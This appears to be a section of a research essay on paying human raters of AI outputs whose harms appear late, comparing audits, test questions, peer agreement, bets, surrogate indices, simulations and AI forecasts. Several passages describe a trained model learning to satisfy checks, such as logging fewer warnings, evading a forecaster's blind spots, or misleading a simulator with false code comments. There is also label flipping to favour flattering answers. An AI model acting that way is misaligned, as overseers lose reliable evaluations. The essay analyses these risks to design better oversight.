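The spreads are standard deviations around an average of 800 units for 1,000 ratings. Raters who complete fewer ratings face more risk relative to their pay. At the 2% audit rate, someone who leaves after 100 ratings has a 13% chance of never being audited, and would then earn nothing from the scheme, however good the work was.

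### How many checks it takes to judge a rater

Companies often want audits both to motivate raters and to identify careless ones. Identifying careless raters takes far more than 20 checks when the ratings are matters of preference. Liu and colleagues model inattentive raters using η, the share of pairs a rater judges carefully. They use this model to ask how many of a rater's choices an expert would have to inspect to tell a good rater from one who is careless in, say, a fifth of cases.

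On three of four preference datasets, this took about 100 to 500 inspections per rater, even with the best possible statistical test. The fourth dataset needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If a rater produced 1,000 ratings a week, a company would have to inspect several hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that the company might as well have the experts do the rating. It would also need a way to check the experts.

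Careful people disagree about close calls, which makes it hard for audits to detect guessing. Suppose that 75% of careful people prefer response A in every pair. A careful rater then agrees with a careful expert 62.5% of the time, and a rater who guesses in a fifth of the pairs agrees 60% of the time. With 20 checks, the agreement rate varies by about 11 points by chance.

Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some pairs twice and counting how often they make the same choice. If careful raters contradict themselves in 1% of repeated pairs, each repeat gives about 66 times as much information about effort as an expert check in this example. (The information per check is c² / (1 − c²η²), where c is 0.98 for repeats and 0.25 for the expert, with η = 0.9.) But consistent raters can still ignore later harms, so the company needs an audit that establishes what happened or would have happened,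 even if it gives less information about effort.

How the company converts audit results into pay also matters. Liu and colleagues compare a two-level contract, which pays a bonus to raters who reach a pass mark, with a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the average result. They measure how much worse off each contract leaves the company than if it could observe the quality of the work directly. As the number of checks, n, grows, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the two-level contract and 1/n under the linear one. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its previous size under the two-level contract and to 25% under the linear one. No other contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n.

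The two-level contract does worse because raters can adjust their effort to the pass mark. As checks become more accurate, a rater can work just carefully enough to pass, with a smaller margin for bad luck. A linear contract rewards each improvement equally. With a linear contract, the company also doesn't have to decide whether 20 audits prove that a rater is careless.

These results apply to raters who dislike risk. A rater who cares only about average pay would respond to a linear contract the same way whether the company did one audit or a thousand, if the company could set the payments freely. Since many raters depend on this income, a company that audits rarely should probably pay in proportion to the average result of a fixed number of audits.

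### Test questions with known answers

Companies can also hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this on Prolific in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They asked 90 people to choose the safer of two responses in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were test questions, and anyone who answered both correctly earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The test questions looked like all the others for 45 people, while for the other 45 they included an instruction to select a particular response to get the bonus.

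With the hidden test questions, people who got both right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for people who missed at least one. With the open instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Hidden questions therefore seem to identify careful raters somewhat better, though the groups were small. The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

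Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that test questions should have answers that are certain and should resemble the ordinary questions. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred of them, because raters can game a small set. They choose the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the recorded labels more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

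This method would be a poor way to find delayed failures because it selects pairs in which one response already looks clearly better, while the company needs pairs in which the better-looking response failed later. The company should look for these among old patches, which would also let it pay raters within a week, as with deferred bonuses. A software team could find the patches that brought a server down and trace each failure to its cause.

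Old records normally cover only the patch that the team installed, so they don't show how the rejected one would have done. A bad patch may also have survived by luck. Once the team knows that heavy traffic exposes the open connections, it can address both problems by running the two patches on a copy of the server under the same traffic. The correct answer then depends on whether the flaw exists, rather than on whether it happened to cause a failure last year. The company should also include old pairs in which the tidier patch held up. Otherwise, raters would learn that the tidy patch is always the wrong answer in a test question, and might start rejecting tidy patches everywhere.

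As with bonuses on old patches, the harder problem is that models change. With an eight-week outcome window, even the newest test question is at least eight weeks old, which is longer than the six-week contract that Lambert describes as typical. If the new model has stopped leaving connections open but now writes code that slowly fills up the disk, the old questions reward raters for finding a flaw it no longer has. The questions may still encourage slow, careful reading, which would turn up some new flaws too, but raters who work out which flaws the tests contain can learn to look only for those.

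A company could combine the two methods. It would base most of the bonus on old cases and pay that part quickly, while following up fully on a small random sample of new outputs. When the follow-up uncovered a new kind of failure, the company could add it to the test questions. Raters would still wait for the part of their pay that depends on new outputs. If the company dropped that part to avoid the wait, raters would have no direct reason to look for flaws that no earlier model had.

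### Agreement on the ratings that nobody audits

Auditing 2% of ratings leaves the other 98% unchecked. Gao and colleagues show that paying raters for agreeing with one another on these can make matters worse, even though every rating would then affect somebody's pay.

Gao and colleagues assume that raters can observe both an item's real quality, which takes effort to judge, and a superficial feature that everyone notices at once, such as an essay's length or grammatical mistakes. If all raters go by the superficial feature, they agree with one another and collect the reward without doing the work. They prove that no payment rule based only on raters' reports can prevent this in every setting, unless the company already knows how those reports should be distributed.

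Audits can break up such a pattern, but the first rater to work carefully now has more to lose. Suppose the company pays $1 for agreement on every unaudited rating and all the other raters pick the tidier patch. A careful rater disagrees with them on one pair in five and loses an average of 20 cents per unaudited rating, on top of the 50 cents of effort. With the $125 audit payment, the company would have to audit about 2.8% of ratings instead of 2% to make careful work worthwhile.

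Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For all the agreement-based schemes they examined, combining agreement pay with audits required at least as many audits as a flat payment for unaudited work. With the flat payment, careful work is also a rater's best choice whatever the other raters do. They report that a grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large university class. They counted only the number of audits because grades cost a university nothing, but a company also has to pay for the bonuses.

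Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) view paying raters for agreement more favorably in *Spot Check Equivalence*. In their model, raters can choose any level of effort, rather than only high or low, and their pay depends on how they rank against one another. In a simulation with 50 raters and 500 tasks, with five raters per task, some simple agreement rules motivated raters at least as well as checking 60% of the tasks against the truth. More complicated rules motivated them about as well as checking a little under 50%.

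The two papers differ mainly in what they assume raters can do. In the simulation, raters honestly report what they see, and those who put in less effort make more random errors, which rarely match anybody else's. They can't all fall back on the same superficial feature, which is the behavior behind Gao and colleagues' result. Gao and colleagues' assumption seems closer to the truth for delayed outcomes, because raters who skip the search for open connections will mostly pick the tidier patch, as will their colleagues, rather than choose at random.

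### Bets that an auditor rarely has to settle

Most random audits check ratings that have nothing wrong with them. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Of arguments and wagers*, describes a way to direct a judge's time to disagreements instead. In the essay, which dates from 2014, Alice and Bob each want to convince Judy of something, but Judy doesn't have time to study the subject. She asks them to bet on what she would believe if she heard all the arguments. If one refuses, she can consider the matter settled. Otherwise, she raises the stakes until either their odds converge, and she can adopt the result as her own probability, or the gap between the odds earns her enough money to pay for her time.

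The same idea could decide which patches to audit. Suppose one rater thinks patch A has a 30% chance of bringing down the server within eight weeks, and another thinks the chance is 5%. The company could pay the second rater $40 for a promise to pay $800 if the server fails, and sell an identical promise to the first rater for $240. The two promises cancel out, so the company earns $200 whatever happens, which covers the cost of an audit. It would have to offer slightly better prices, since each rater expects only to break even at these. If both raters thought the chance was 5%, there would be no bet and no audit.

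Few raters could afford to owe $800. Christiano suggests replacing money with points that stand for minutes of the judge's attention. Anyone who runs out can't make further claims. With N similar claims, nobody should stake more than about 1/√N of the total on one of them (a tenth for 100 claims), or luck would matter too much. People can also bet on smaller claims within an argument. For example, raters could bet on whether patch A leaves connections open, which an engineer can check in an hour, instead of waiting eight weeks to see whether a server fails.

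In the comments, a reader called cousin_it argued that the final odds would depend on who was richer or more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that the scheme works as long as someone is willing to risk as much as the judge's time is worth, and that otherwise the judge has to give people a budget of minutes to bet with. The same reader worried that two experts could cooperate to mislead the judge on questions with more than two possible answers. Christiano agreed that the scheme relies on some experts wanting to argue for the truth.

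Another reader, Sebastian Marshall, doubted that people would offer fair odds. Someone who is 99% sure should in theory accept a bet at 80 to 1, but Marshall would not, because the other person's willingness to bet suggests a mistake somewhere. A rater who has found a subtle flaw might back down for the same reason when a colleague is confident that the patch is fine.

Both raters can also miss the same delayed problem. If neither looks for the open connections, they agree, and the patch doesn't go to an auditor. A company could use bets to choose some of its audits, but it would still need to pick others at random.

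### Forecasts of 3,000 research claims

The Replication Markets project comes close to a large trial of payment based on rare checks. It was part of SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA to estimate how trustworthy published findings in the social and behavioral sciences are. Participants forecast whether a claim would hold up if other researchers repeated the study with new data. According to the recruiting post *Help forecast study replication in this social science*, the organizers planned to cover 3,000 claims between mid-2019 and mid-2020, offered more than $100,000 in prizes, and hoped for 500 forecasters. With that many forecasters, the prizes would come to about $200 per person, or 7 cents per forecast for someone who covered every claim.

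According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE sampled claims from 3,900 papers but attempted to replicate findings from only 164 of them, of which 49% held up. Mody and colleagues' *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports the accuracy of the forecasts on 37 replications, or about 1.2% of the 3,000 papers that people had assessed.

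Replication Markets predicted the result correctly for 73% of those 37 claims. In 76% of pairs made up of one claim that replicated and one that didn't, the forecasts ranked the two correctly. The organizers had hoped to beat 80% accuracy and put the accuracy of four previous markets at about 75%. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) describes four earlier projects that forecast the results of organized replication efforts, so participants could expect somebody to check their answers. The similar accuracy suggests that people will still make useful forecasts when most forecasts are never checked. But the claims and forecasters differed, and with only 37 results, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 59% and 87%.

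The project also can't show that payment improved the forecasts. A second SCORE team, repliCATS, had groups discuss each paper in a structured way and then combined their estimates. It ranked claims as well as Replication Markets did and was correct 68% of the time. The difference in accuracy between the two teams could easily be due to chance. The fairest test would have had the same people forecast similar claims with and without payment, or with different chances that a claim would be checked.

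In a smaller project, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on 41 experiments and used the market prices to select studies for replication. Selecting studies this way can direct checks to the most informative cases, but it also lets forecasters influence which of their forecasts are checked. A company that used raters' answers to choose what to audit would face the same problem as the software team whose raters could steer it away from patch A.

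None of these forecasters had to judge how much a late cost should matter compared with an early one, so the results can't be used to estimate how much people discount late costs. They do provide some evidence about effort and accuracy when checks are rare.

### Costs that auditors look for

The earlier model of a rater's choice, with w as the rater's weight on a later cost and κ as the strength of the bonus, shows how audits would affect measured discounting. Let h be the share of the cost that auditors count, either because they find it only some of the time or because they find it and underestimate it. If the bonus rewards benefits minus costs, the new measured weight is

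(w + κh) / (1 + κ)

This is an average of the rater's weight and the auditors' weight, so a strong bonus makes raters discount in much the same way as the auditors. The table uses k = 0.01 per day and κ = 2, as before.

| Cost | Weight without audits | Share that auditors count | Weight with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server failure on day 30 | 0.77 | 100% | 0.92 |
| Server failure on day 180 | 0.36 | 100% | 0.79 |
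| Server failure on day 180 | 0.36 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Security hole exploited on day 30 | 0.77 | 0% | 0.26 |
| Security hole exploited on day 180 | 0.36 | 0% | 0.12 |

The bonus makes raters give a cost more weight only if the share of it that auditors count, h, is greater than the weight raters already gave it, w. For a failure on day 180, if auditors count less than 36% of the cost, the bonus makes raters discount it more than they did before.

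Expert audits don't have to give less weight to harm that occurs after a cutoff, as bonuses based on an outcome window do. An engineer who reads the code today can spot a flaw that would bring down the server in six months. But any kind of harm that isn't on the engineer's checklist gets less weight, however early it occurs. If the auditors test for crashes and ignore security, a security hole exploited on day 30 gets less weight than a crash on day 180. Engineers paid by the hour to do quick audits may also miss the same late problems that raters miss.

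If the company only deducts money for problems that auditors find, the problems they ignore keep their old weight, and the weight on the others becomes w + κh, which can again be too high. These figures also assume that the company divides the payments by p. If it audits 2% of ratings but pays no more per audit than it would if it checked them all, κ falls from 2 to 0.04, and the weight on the day-30 server failure rises only from 0.77 to 0.78.

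A researcher testing such a scheme should therefore vary the kind of harm as well as the delay. If every pair in the trial involved a server failure, and the auditors checked for server failures, raters would seem to have stopped discounting delayed harms while they gave less attention to security than before.

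## Settling pay before the outcome is known

Deferred bonuses, scored forecasts and long follow-up audits make raters wait for at least part of their money. A company can pay sooner by basing pay on a stand-in outcome that is known before the real one, such as early signs of trouble, simulated consequences, other people's judgments or an AI model's forecast.

The formula for audits also applies here if h is the share of a later cost that the stand-in predicts. If the stand-in predicts little of the harm on day 180, a bonus based on benefits minus costs will make raters discount that harm more than before.

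### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The simplest early signal is that nothing has failed yet. Suppose the software team pays a rater $10 at the end of week two if the server is still up. Patch A has a 30% chance of stopping the server in week six, while a third patch, C, has a 20% chance of stopping it in the first few days. Either failure costs $400, so C has the lower expected cost, at $80 against $120. But a rater who picks A is certain to get the $10, while one who picks C gets $8 on average. Paying on this signal therefore gives raters an incentive to choose patches that fail late over patches that fail early.

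Settling pay early also distorts comparisons between raters. Suppose one patch in ten fails within eight weeks, with failures spread evenly over that period. Of the patches that a new rater picked over the past two weeks, only about 1.25% will have failed so far. An equally good rater whose patches are all more than eight weeks old will have a failure rate of 10%.

The company could instead treat such outcomes as pending and pay only what the silence is worth. Let p be the chance that a patch fails within the outcome window, and F(t) the share of those failures that normally appear by time t. If nothing has happened by then, the chance of a later failure is

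p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t))

With p = 10% and half of all failures appearing by week three, a patch that has lasted three weeks still has a 5.3% chance of failing. The company would pay 94.7% of the bonus, or $11.84 of the $12.50 in the earlier example. This is fair for an average patch but too much for patch A, whose flaw doesn't show before week six. Patch A still has a 30% chance of failing, so the fair payment is only $8.75. The company would need a separate F(t) for each kind of flaw, and it can't choose the right one without knowing which flaw the patch has.

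### Early indicators

Early measurements can reveal more than silence does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term results into one prediction of the long-term result. They fit the prediction to older data that include both, and then apply it to new cases that are too recent for a long-term result. The index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average long-term outcome Y among past cases with the same early measurements s and the same starting characteristics x.

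Suppose that, based on old records, a patch's chance of failing within eight weeks is 4%, plus 3 percentage points for every 100 connections still open after a week, plus half a point for every warning in the server's log. After a week, patch A has 800 open connections and four warnings, so its index, the predicted chance of failure, is 30%. Patch B has no open connections and two warnings, so its index is 5%. If the team pays $12.50 times the predicted chance that the patch will hold, the rater gets $8.75 for picking A or $11.88 for picking B, seven weeks earlier than with the deferred bonus. The average pay is the same as with the deferred bonus, but what each rater gets depends less on luck.

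The method's key assumption, called surrogacy, is that once the team knows the early measurements, knowing which patch it installed doesn't help it predict a later failure. Light traffic in the first week would break this assumption. Almost no connections would pile up, so patch A's index would be only 6%. The rater would earn just 13 cents less for picking A than for picking B, even though the true chance of failure was still 30% for A and 5% for B. The method also assumes that the same measurements lead to the same long-term results in the old and new data, which would be false if a new model's patches failed in new ways.

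Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They fitted the index to data on 13,725 people in three other places, then used it to estimate the Riverside effect without Riverside's long-term results. With one quarter of data, the estimate was 1.1 points, which was far too low despite a standard error of only 0.3. With six quarters, it was 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect faded. The index needed a sixth of the full period to become accurate. Nobody knows the equivalent share for AI outputs, and a company could find out only by following some outputs until their final outcomes are known.

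Online platforms have faced this problem for years, because most of their experiments last a few weeks but they care about results much later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that the early and late effects of a change usually point in the same direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the benefit of running more tests outweighs the lost reliability.

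However, the workshop participants named changes to content quality, which is what raters judge, as one of the main exceptions. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters. Removing the filters against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements had the biggest effect. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A company that paid raters according to users' activity in the following month would reward them for favoring clickbait.

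People can also game an indicator once money depends on it. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that knows day-7 activity has predicted day-60 activity, and starts sending users a notification every seven days. A rater who knows that the team counts log warnings likewise has a reason to prefer patches that log less, and a model trained on those ratings will learn to write them. The link between few warnings and few failures would then weaken. Even without gaming, an indicator can mislead in a similar way if hidden factors affect both early and late results. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how short-term engagement can rise while long-term retention falls. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) both propose corrections.

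Sigerson and colleagues recommend checking any index against at least a few long experiments of the same type. The participants also preferred simple indicators, because decision makers stop trusting an index when nobody can explain why it changed. Raters who lost money because of an index would have even more reason to want an explanation.

### Simulated consequences

A company can also simulate what would happen next. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this to improve ratings, not to settle pay. A language model simulates what a user would probably do after reading an output and what would follow, and the rater sees the simulation before rating the output.

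Researchers tested two chatbots on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant shopped for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about product features. Half used a chatbot trained on ratings of the conversation alone, and half used one trained on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. Another language model had supplied both sets of training ratings. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

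| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

The last column counts an unsuitable product as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable product as 1.

The first ratings did not show that one chatbot was much worse than the other. The same people gave both ratings in one sitting and their pay did not change, so the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 came from what they had learned. The drop was probably larger among buyers, since people who bought nothing learned nothing new.

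A developer should therefore try showing raters the consequences before it tries basing pay on them. Raters who see an accurate outcome no longer have to notice the harm (q) or estimate it (m). But the experiment can't show how information affects discounting. The product lacked the feature from the start and buyers found out within minutes, so nobody had to weigh a defect that would appear in week six against one that would appear today.

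To settle pay with a simulation, the team could run it many times for the chosen patch and pay the rater the same day, in proportion to the share of runs in which the server stayed up. This fails if the simulation misses the patch's flaw, and the AI's output may itself cause the simulation to miss it. Liang and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the chatbot's claims out of the simulation. For example, whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so exaggerating doesn't help the chatbot.

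A company could do the same with career advice by giving the simulating model only the user's decision and situation. But a model has to read a patch to predict what it will do, and a false comment in the code that every connection closes could mislead the model as easily as a rater. Running the code on a copy of the server would avoid this problem.

The designer also has to decide how far ahead the simulation runs and how much weight to give later results. Liang and colleagues' formula for the user's benefit multiplies each later result by a discount factor. If raters saw only one overall score based on such a formula, their ratings would reflect the designer's discounting. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events would need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

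### A skilled group's forecast

A third option is to score raters against other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The company can pay as soon as both groups have answered.

In one experiment, 1,284 people on Prolific forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. The researchers told one group that the five most accurate people would win $100 each. They offered a second group the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group could win $100 only by lottery.

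| Prize depended on | Median error, central forecast | Median error, whole range | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| The superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

Predicting the superforecasters worked as well as predicting the outcome on the central forecasts. It did slightly worse when the researchers scored the whole range of values that people considered likely (p = 0.03), but still clearly better than the lottery.

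*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes this set-up as closer to scoring against a proxy than to reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters' prizes depended on what really happened, so they had a reason to be right, not just to agree. A company could copy this by having a few experienced engineers wait eight weeks for the outcome-based part of their pay, while everyone else earned theirs within days by predicting the engineers' forecasts.

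The engineers could also forecast what the rejected patch would have done, which the team never observes. Karger and colleagues used the method this way in a second study, in which two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without various policies.

Without a panel that tries to be right, forecasters can earn the prize with any answer they all share. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling, and in each case none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always works hard, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, then the careful answer is the only one that none of them would gain by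 abandoning.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore what only they know, which is a more serious problem for rare flaws. A rater who finds the open connections but expects the panel to miss them should report a low risk. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact and they share what they find, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But few companies would pay 50 engineers to read one patch. With five engineers, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is 59%. If they work separately and the company uses their median forecast, the result changes only if at least three find the flaw, which has a less than 1% chance of happening.

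A company could use a single judge instead. In *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, forecasters earned more for better predictions of what one researcher would conclude after working on a claim for 45 minutes. They didn't know which claims she would evaluate, so they had a reason to take all of them seriously, as with spot checks. But they would also have gained by learning her habits, and her conclusions could have been wrong.

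### Agreement among raters

Most raters compare outputs rather than make forecasts. The simplest scheme for them is to pay a bonus whenever a second rater picks the same output, which the company can do as soon as both have answered. Gao and colleagues' work on audits showed how such pay can reward raters for taking the same shortcut. Even if every rater works hard and reports honestly, paying for agreement can preserve a bias they all share.

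Suppose a rater's bonus depends on how much colleagues value the chosen output, and colleagues give a later cost an average weight of w̄. Then w̄ replaces h in the formula for audits, and the rater's new measured weight is

(w + κw̄) / (1 + κ)

Suppose that, for a cost on day 30, w̄ is 0.77 and κ is 2. A patient rater who gave the cost a weight of 0.95 now gives it 0.83, and an impatient one who gave it 0.50 now gives it 0.68. The average over all raters stays at 0.77, however large the bonus. The ratings become more consistent but remain just as short-sighted on average, and a company that judges quality by agreement would think they had improved.

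Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write and rate corrections to posts, gives raters reputation points for a similar kind of agreement. Raters gain points when their rating matches the status that the note eventually gets, helpful or not helpful, and lose points when it doesn't. They need points before they can write notes. Ratings on notes that get neither status don't count, so the system doesn't treat pending cases as successes. But most notes never get either status, and a rater who wants points does best by choosing notes whose final status looks obvious.

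An algorithm decides a note's status, marking it as helpful only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This protects against a bias on one side of an argument, but not against one that both sides share. If programmers of every kind prefer tidy code, a similar rule would approve patch A and reward everyone who picked it. A later server failure would not change the points, because the status depends only on ratings.

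### Forecasts by AI models

An AI model can forecast the outcome of every output within minutes and at little cost. On questions about public events, the best systems now do about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

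Other comparisons have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, which is a fair point but doesn't apply to the Metaculus results. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that a bot was leading another Metaculus tournament in August and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems.

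It is much less certain that these systems can predict which patch will fail. Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about public events, and ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price for some of them. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had beaten that price after correction for the number of tests. No market prices the risk that patch A will stop the server. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that the accuracy of earlier models varied sharply with the subject and wording of the question. A company should therefore test a forecasting model on its own old patches, using only those that failed or held after the model's training data ended.

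The company could settle pay by scoring a rater's forecast r against the model's forecast f and paying K × [1 − (r − f)²]. Raters would then earn the most by reporting the forecast they expect from the model. Suppose the model fails to detect the open connections and assigns both patches a 5% chance of failure. With K = $10, a rater who finds the flaw and reports 30% for patch A gets $9.38, while one who copies the model gets $10, so raters would lose money by reporting information that the model's forecast leaves out.

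The risk is greatest when the forecasting model has the same faults as the model being rated, perhaps because the same developer trained both on similar data. Suppose 20% of patches leave connections open. If the forecasting model misses the flaw in a fifth of these patches, 4% of all patches have an undetected flaw. If it tends to miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the patches, and so misses four fifths, the figure rises to 16%.

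Training can then make the forecasts too optimistic. When raters follow the forecasts, they penalize the flaws that the forecasting model detects, so the rated model learns to avoid those and keeps the others. Eventually the forecasting model can't detect most of the remaining flaws, and it predicts few failures even though the patches still fail.

A company can reduce this risk by using a forecasting model from another developer and giving it evidence that the rated model never had, such as logs from a test server. It should also compare the forecasts with real outcomes for a random sample of patches. Combining many models won't necessarily help, because even excellent ones could miss the same problems. A larger team can also be less accurate. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots did far worse than the ten best, losing to the professionals by 12 points per question.

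### Paying part now and correcting later

A company can also base part of the pay on the stand-in and the rest on the real outcome. In the deferred-bonus example, careful review costs the rater 50 cents and raises the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points, and the rater values a dollar in week eight at 80 cents. Suppose careful review also raises the chance of passing a check in week one by 5 percentage points, and the rater values money in week one in full. The table shows combinations of the two payments that make careful review just worthwhile if the check works.

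| Bonus in week one | Bonus in week eight | Gain from careful review if the check works | Gain if the check misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $5.00 | $6.25 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| $8.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| $10.00 | $0 | $0.50 | $0 |

With an even split, a rater who knows that the check misses slow failures gains only 25 cents from looking for them, too little to justify 50 cents' worth of effort. The company could keep the full $12.50 in week eight and add the early bonus on top, but that bonus wouldn't make raters more careful wherever the check fails. A sensible plan would start with a small early share and raise it only as the check proves accurate.

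The team could also treat the early payment as an advance, paying what the stand-in predicts and correcting the amount once the outcome is known. After a week of light traffic, the rater who picked patch A would get $11.75. If the server then failed in week six, the rater would owe all of it back, but the team couldn't collect it because of limited liability. The team could deduct the debt from later bonuses, but a rater who expected a failure could leave first.

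Forecast scores seem to allow a safer advance. Under the $10 quadratic rule, a rater who reports a 30% chance of failure will earn at least $5.10, so the company could pay that immediately and add $4.00 in week eight if the patch holds. But the advance grows with the reported risk, which gives impatient raters a reason to exaggerate. If q is the rater's true belief, D is today's value of a dollar paid in week eight, and reports can't exceed 50%, the best report becomes

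r = 1 − D(1 − q)

With D = 0.80, a rater who believes the probability is 5% reports 24%, and one who believes it is 30% reports 44%. The gap between the two patches shrinks from 25 percentage points to 20, so the developer would count patch A's extra risk as $80 instead of $100.

The company can avoid this by asking for two forecasts and paying for each separately. The rater would predict what the stand-in will show in week one and whether the server will fail within eight weeks. Payment for the first forecast would arrive early and would not depend on the second. If a rater predicts a clean first week but a high risk of later failure, the team learns where its stand-in may be wrong while it still has time to act.

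When the stand-in is an AI forecast, the correction can reward raters for improving on it. Once the outcome x is known (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the company pays

K × [(f − x)² − (r − x)²]

The rater can't change the first term, so an honest forecast still has the highest expected payment, K(f − q)². If the model says 5% for patch A and the rater rightly believes 30%, the rater can expect about 63 cents with K = $10. A rater who copies the model earns nothing from the correction. The payment can be negative, so the company would have to add a fixed amount. In this example, $2.50 is enough if reports can't exceed 50%, but the company would have to add up to $10 when the model predicts a high risk. Raters would earn most by finding flaws the model had missed, though they would have to wait until week eight for that part of their pay.

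## How much an outcome says about one rating

A company that waits for the real outcome may still learn little about the rater, because other people affect what happens between the rating and the outcome. When failures are rare, a bonus for good outcomes also depends mostly on luck.

### From a choice to a crash

The two-patch example is unusually simple because the team installs the patch that the rater picked. In most projects, a developer combines many raters' choices into one reward model. Liu and colleagues, who modeled inattentive raters, describe the reward model as only one ingredient in the later training. When a user's server crashes months afterwards, nothing links the crash to a particular rater.

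The developer could pay every rater according to how often the finished model fails, but then each rater would barely affect their own bonus. Suppose 50 raters share the work equally, and careful work by all of them would cut the failure rate by 2 percentage points. One careful rater would then cut it by about 0.04 points. To give that rater the same incentive as someone who could cut it by the full 2 points, the developer has to make the bonus for each point 50 times as large, and has to offer it to all 50 raters.

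A technique called influence functions can trace part of the path. It estimates how a trained model would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to reward models:

influence of label i = −(gradient of validation error)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of error on label i)

The last factor gives the direction in which label i pushes the model, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the total training error curves in each direction. The first factor shows whether the push raises or lowers the error on a validation set, a separate collection of trusted comparisons. A positive result means the label makes the model worse.

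Min and colleagues trained reward models on 15,000 comparisons after flipping 4 to 7% of the labels to favor long or flattering answers. Their method for detecting bad labels found the flipped ones better than GPT-4o and several other detectors. On the original data, people judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong, so a company that cut pay for every flagged label would penalize raters for slightly more correct labels than wrong ones. The method finds only the faults that its validation set covers, so to trace delayed failures, a developer would need a validation set of comparisons whose delayed failures were already known.

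Paying for what happens to the rated output itself is easier, but users often change or discard outputs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. Only 59.4% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved changes, and developers deleted about 30%. A discarded patch has no outcome, and an edited one may fail because of the edit.

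The outcome also depends on the project. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 open-source projects for up to 13 months. AI-written code needed more later changes than human code in some projects and fewer in others. Its burden relative to human code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project accepted without review. A rater whose patches go to a project with weak reviews will have a worse record than an equally good colleague whose patches go to a project with stronger ones.

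### How often AI-written code needs fixing

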